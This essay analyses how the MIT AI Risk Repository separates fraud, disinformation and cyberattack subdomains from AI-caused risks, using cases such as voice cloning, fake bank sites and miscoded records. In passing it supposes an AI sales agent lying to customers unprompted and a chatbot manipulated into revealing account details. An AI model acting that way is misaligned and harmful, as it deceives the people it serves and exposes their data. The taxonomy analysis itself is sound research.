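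Slattery and colleagues associate 4.3 with deception and 4.2 with malware, but readers have to infer that the dividing line is between deceiving people and attacking computers. This distinction works badly for phishing, in which a criminal gets into a computer by sending a false message that tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file.

It also misses attacks on AI systems, which have their own subdomain (2.2). A thief who manipulates a bank's chatbot into revealing account details wants money, like any scammer, but exploits a weakness in an AI system. This case fits the definition of 2.2 better than those of 4.2 or 4.3.

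### Why the Causal Taxonomy doesn't separate them

The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by who causes them, whether they do so on purpose, and when. The results are similar for all three kinds of malicious use. For comparison, the table includes two subdomains about AI systems themselves: AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) and AI possessing dangerous capabilities (7.2).

| Subdomain | Human cause | AI cause | Intentional | Post-deployment |
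| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 72% | 11% | 89% | 90% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% | 14% | 85% | 89% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 81% | 6% | 82% | 94% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 8% | 74% | 52% | 33% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 7% | 90% | 70% | 45% |

The similarity is to be expected, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the whole domain as intentional misuse by bad actors.

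The differences between the three subdomains are also small in absolute terms. With about 75 records in 4.3, the nine-point gap in human cause between 4.1 and 4.3 amounts to about seven records. The paper's percentages imply roughly 60 records of deliberate human acts in each subdomain, so a reader who knows only that a domain 4 record describes such an act would have about a one-in-three chance of guessing its subdomain.

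The Causal Taxonomy is much more useful at the border with domain 7. Coders attributed most records in 7.1 and 7.2 to an AI system, but very few in 4.3.

### Five cases

**A cloned relative's voice asks for money.** This case belongs in 4.3, whose short definition includes impersonating a trusted person for illegitimate financial benefit. The long description of 4.1 makes the boundary less clear because it gives nearly the same act as an example, in which cybercriminals send AI-made phishing messages tailored to each recipient, sometimes with the cloned voice of a loved one.

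Slattery and colleagues cite the report by Gabriel and colleagues for the cloned voice in 4.1, and papers by Weidinger and colleagues for the trusted-contact scam in 4.3. The long descriptions reflect the coding, so coders probably filed some of the phishing material under 4.1. The short definition of 4.1 includes no such example, so the short definitions are a better guide to the boundary between 4.1 and 4.3.

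**A clone of a candidate's voice misleads voters.** If the recording is released to the public and gives a false polling date, it belongs in 4.1. The aim is to manipulate a political process, and the long description of 4.1 includes spreading incorrect information about elections. A consultant paid to make the recording also gains personally, but the operation is still political.

If the cloned candidate asks supporters for donations and a criminal keeps the money, 4.3 fits better because the aim is now theft, even though the voice and audience may be the same. When a framework mentions only "cloned voices of politicians" and not their purpose, the coder has to choose which subdomain applies.

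**A fake bank site installs malware.** This case could fit either subdomain, because the long description of 4.3 includes fraudulent websites and the short definition of 4.2 includes malware. Both definitions are about "using AI systems" for something, so the choice can depend on what the AI contributed. 4.3 fits better if AI built the site and the criminal bought ordinary malware, while 4.2 fits better if AI wrote the malware and a person copied the bank's page by hand.

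If AI was used for both the fraud and the cyberattack, the coder has to decide which matters more. The criminal's financial motive points to 4.3, but the short definition of 4.2 covers malware whatever its author's motive. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, raises the same problem because it is both extortion and an attack on a computer.

**A blackmailer uses a sexual deepfake.** This is the easiest of the five cases, because the definition of 4.3 includes both blackmail and the creation of sexual imagery. It is harder if the victim is a legislator and the blackmailer wants a vote instead of money, because the aim is then political, as in 4.1. 4.3 still seems right, since its definition lists blackmail and a vote can be an advantage too. 4.1 covers disinformation campaigns, surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and one threat against one person is none of these.

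**An AI system deceives someone for its own goal.** Subdomain 7.1 covers AI systems that act against human goals or ethical standards, including through deception and manipulation. Subdomain 7.2 covers AI systems that have the capabilities to do so. Slattery and colleagues originally had one category for both, but split it to separate behaviour from capability. An AI system that deceives someone to get money for itself belongs in 7.1, while a warning that future systems may be persuasive enough to do so belongs in 7.2.

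The long description of 7.2 includes an example close to fraud, in which an AI system persuades people to transfer property to entities controlled by "the AI or its user". Such a case belongs in 4.3 if a user directs the deception for personal gain, and in 7.1 if the AI system deceives people for a goal of its own.

The hardest case to classify is an AI agent that a user tells to increase sales and that starts lying to customers without being asked to. Subdomain 7.1 fits better at first, because its definition covers conduct that conflicts with ethical standards. If the user finds out and lets the agent continue, the case starts to look like ordinary fraud, and a coder could reasonably choose either 7.1 or 4.3.

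### Where coders put the difficult records

Several records in PromptRiskDB's unofficial copy don't sit comfortably in their subdomain, and they show the kinds of choices that coders face.

The clearest mismatch is a record from Anwar and colleagues' 2024 survey of language model safety. PromptRiskDB files it under 4.3, on the page *Misinformation and Manipulation*, but the text is about fake news, propaganda, networks of automated social media accounts and influence operations. It doesn't mention personal gain. The word "manipulation" in the heading may have led the coder to choose 4.3, but the text fits the definition of 4.1 better. PromptRiskDB files a similar record under 4.1. That record comes from a 2023 UK government report on frontier AI and is about false information spread to cause disruption or persuade people on political issues.

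Tailoring a message to the individual doesn't decide the subdomain either. PromptRiskDB's *AI's persuasive capabilities are misused to gain influence and promote harmful ideologies* is under 4.1, though it concerns tools that adapt their arguments to specific users and that "self-interested" actors could misuse, which could easily describe targeted manipulation. Its title emphasises influence and ideology, so 4.1 is the more natural choice.

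Maham and Küspert's record on cybercrime is easier to defend. Its heading suggests 4.2, but the description on PromptRiskDB's *Cybercrime* page gives fraud as its example of cybercrime "in the broader sense", meaning crime that relies on computer systems. A coder who went by the description would choose 4.3.

The record on fraudulent services from Gabriel and colleagues is a real entry that resembles the fake bank site example. PromptRiskDB's *Harmful Content Generation at Scale* page reasonably lists it under 4.3, since most of it concerns deception and theft. But a search limited to 4.2 would miss its warning about malware.

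The text on PromptRiskDB's *Scams* page, filed under 4.3, is about content that supports a political agenda and doesn't mention scams. The *Disinformation* page, filed under 4.1, opens with the same sentence. The heading and text of the scams record probably don't belong together, which may be a copying mistake in either the repository or PromptRiskDB's copy.

Real incidents can also combine all these elements. An AI Incident Database entry dated October 2025 describes an investment scam that allegedly used spoofed news sites, deepfakes, synthetic audio and domain cloaking, which hides a site's real content from reviewers. Fake news sites are a common tool of disinformation, and cloaking is a trick against computer systems. The classifier assigned the incident to 4.3, which matches the scam's apparent aim of taking investors' money.

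### Do the borders make the counts unreliable?

Each record counts in only one subdomain, so close decisions affect the figures. For example, Maham and Küspert's cybercrime record is the only one of theirs that PromptRiskDB lists under 4.3, and the published grid in the 2026 paper marks their framework as covering that subdomain. If the coder had chosen 4.2 for this record, fraud would have appeared in 26 of the 72 classifiable frameworks instead of 27, and its share would have fallen from 37.5% to about 36%. The figure for 4.2 would have stayed the same, because the framework is already marked there.

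At least eight of the 27 frameworks have only one record in this subdomain in PromptRiskDB's copy, so each would no longer be counted under 4.3 if that record moved. Frameworks with several records are less affected by a single move. The framework by Anwar and colleagues has three, so it would still be counted even if its record on propaganda moved to 4.1.

Comparisons between shares of records are more sensitive to coding errors when the subdomains are nearly the same size. If ten records moved from 4.3 to 4.1, the printed share for 4.3 would fall from 5% to 4% and the share for 4.1 would rise from 6% to 7%. There is no evidence that coders misfiled that many, but without a reliability test, a one-point difference between these subdomains is too small to rely on.

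Moving records within domain 4 doesn't affect the domain's totals. Slattery and colleagues found that 16% of records and 73% of frameworks concern malicious use, and those figures stay the same whether phishing is classified as fraud, disinformation or a cyberattack. Only decisions about the boundary with other domains, such as whether an AI agent's lies belong in 7.1, could change them.

Slattery and colleagues argue for accepting some imprecision because people who use different categories have trouble comparing their work. They cite a joint roadmap from the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which called shared terminology and taxonomies essential for managing AI risk across jurisdictions. They also observe that existing taxonomies tend to be either comprehensive with overlapping categories or simple with gaps, and acknowledge that their own gives up some precision to cover more risks.

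This is a good argument for going through all 24 subdomains as a checklist when designing an AI system, which is one of the repository's recommended uses. A developer who considers both fraud and cyberattacks should think of the fake bank site whichever category contains it. For this purpose, a short list that everyone recognises matters more than exact borders between categories.

Shared categories also let people connect different kinds of evidence. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool that displays a subdomain's risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. Without common categories, someone would have to match the datasets by hand. But displaying records by subdomain makes the borders matter more, because a user who opens only the fraud page won't see a phishing record filed under disinformation. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge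 that each incident has a single domain even though incidents often span several, and they limit the comparisons the tool offers because of weaknesses like this. Its search covers all the datasets at once, which should help users find records filed elsewhere.

Still, the repository can use a shared set of categories without limiting each record to one. A single category makes the shares easy to add up and prevents double counting. The team could keep both advantages by using the main category for its totals and adding an optional second one for records that fit two categories. Maham and Küspert's record would then have fraud as its main category and cybercrime as its second, and anyone could count how many records in 4.3 involve hacking or politics.
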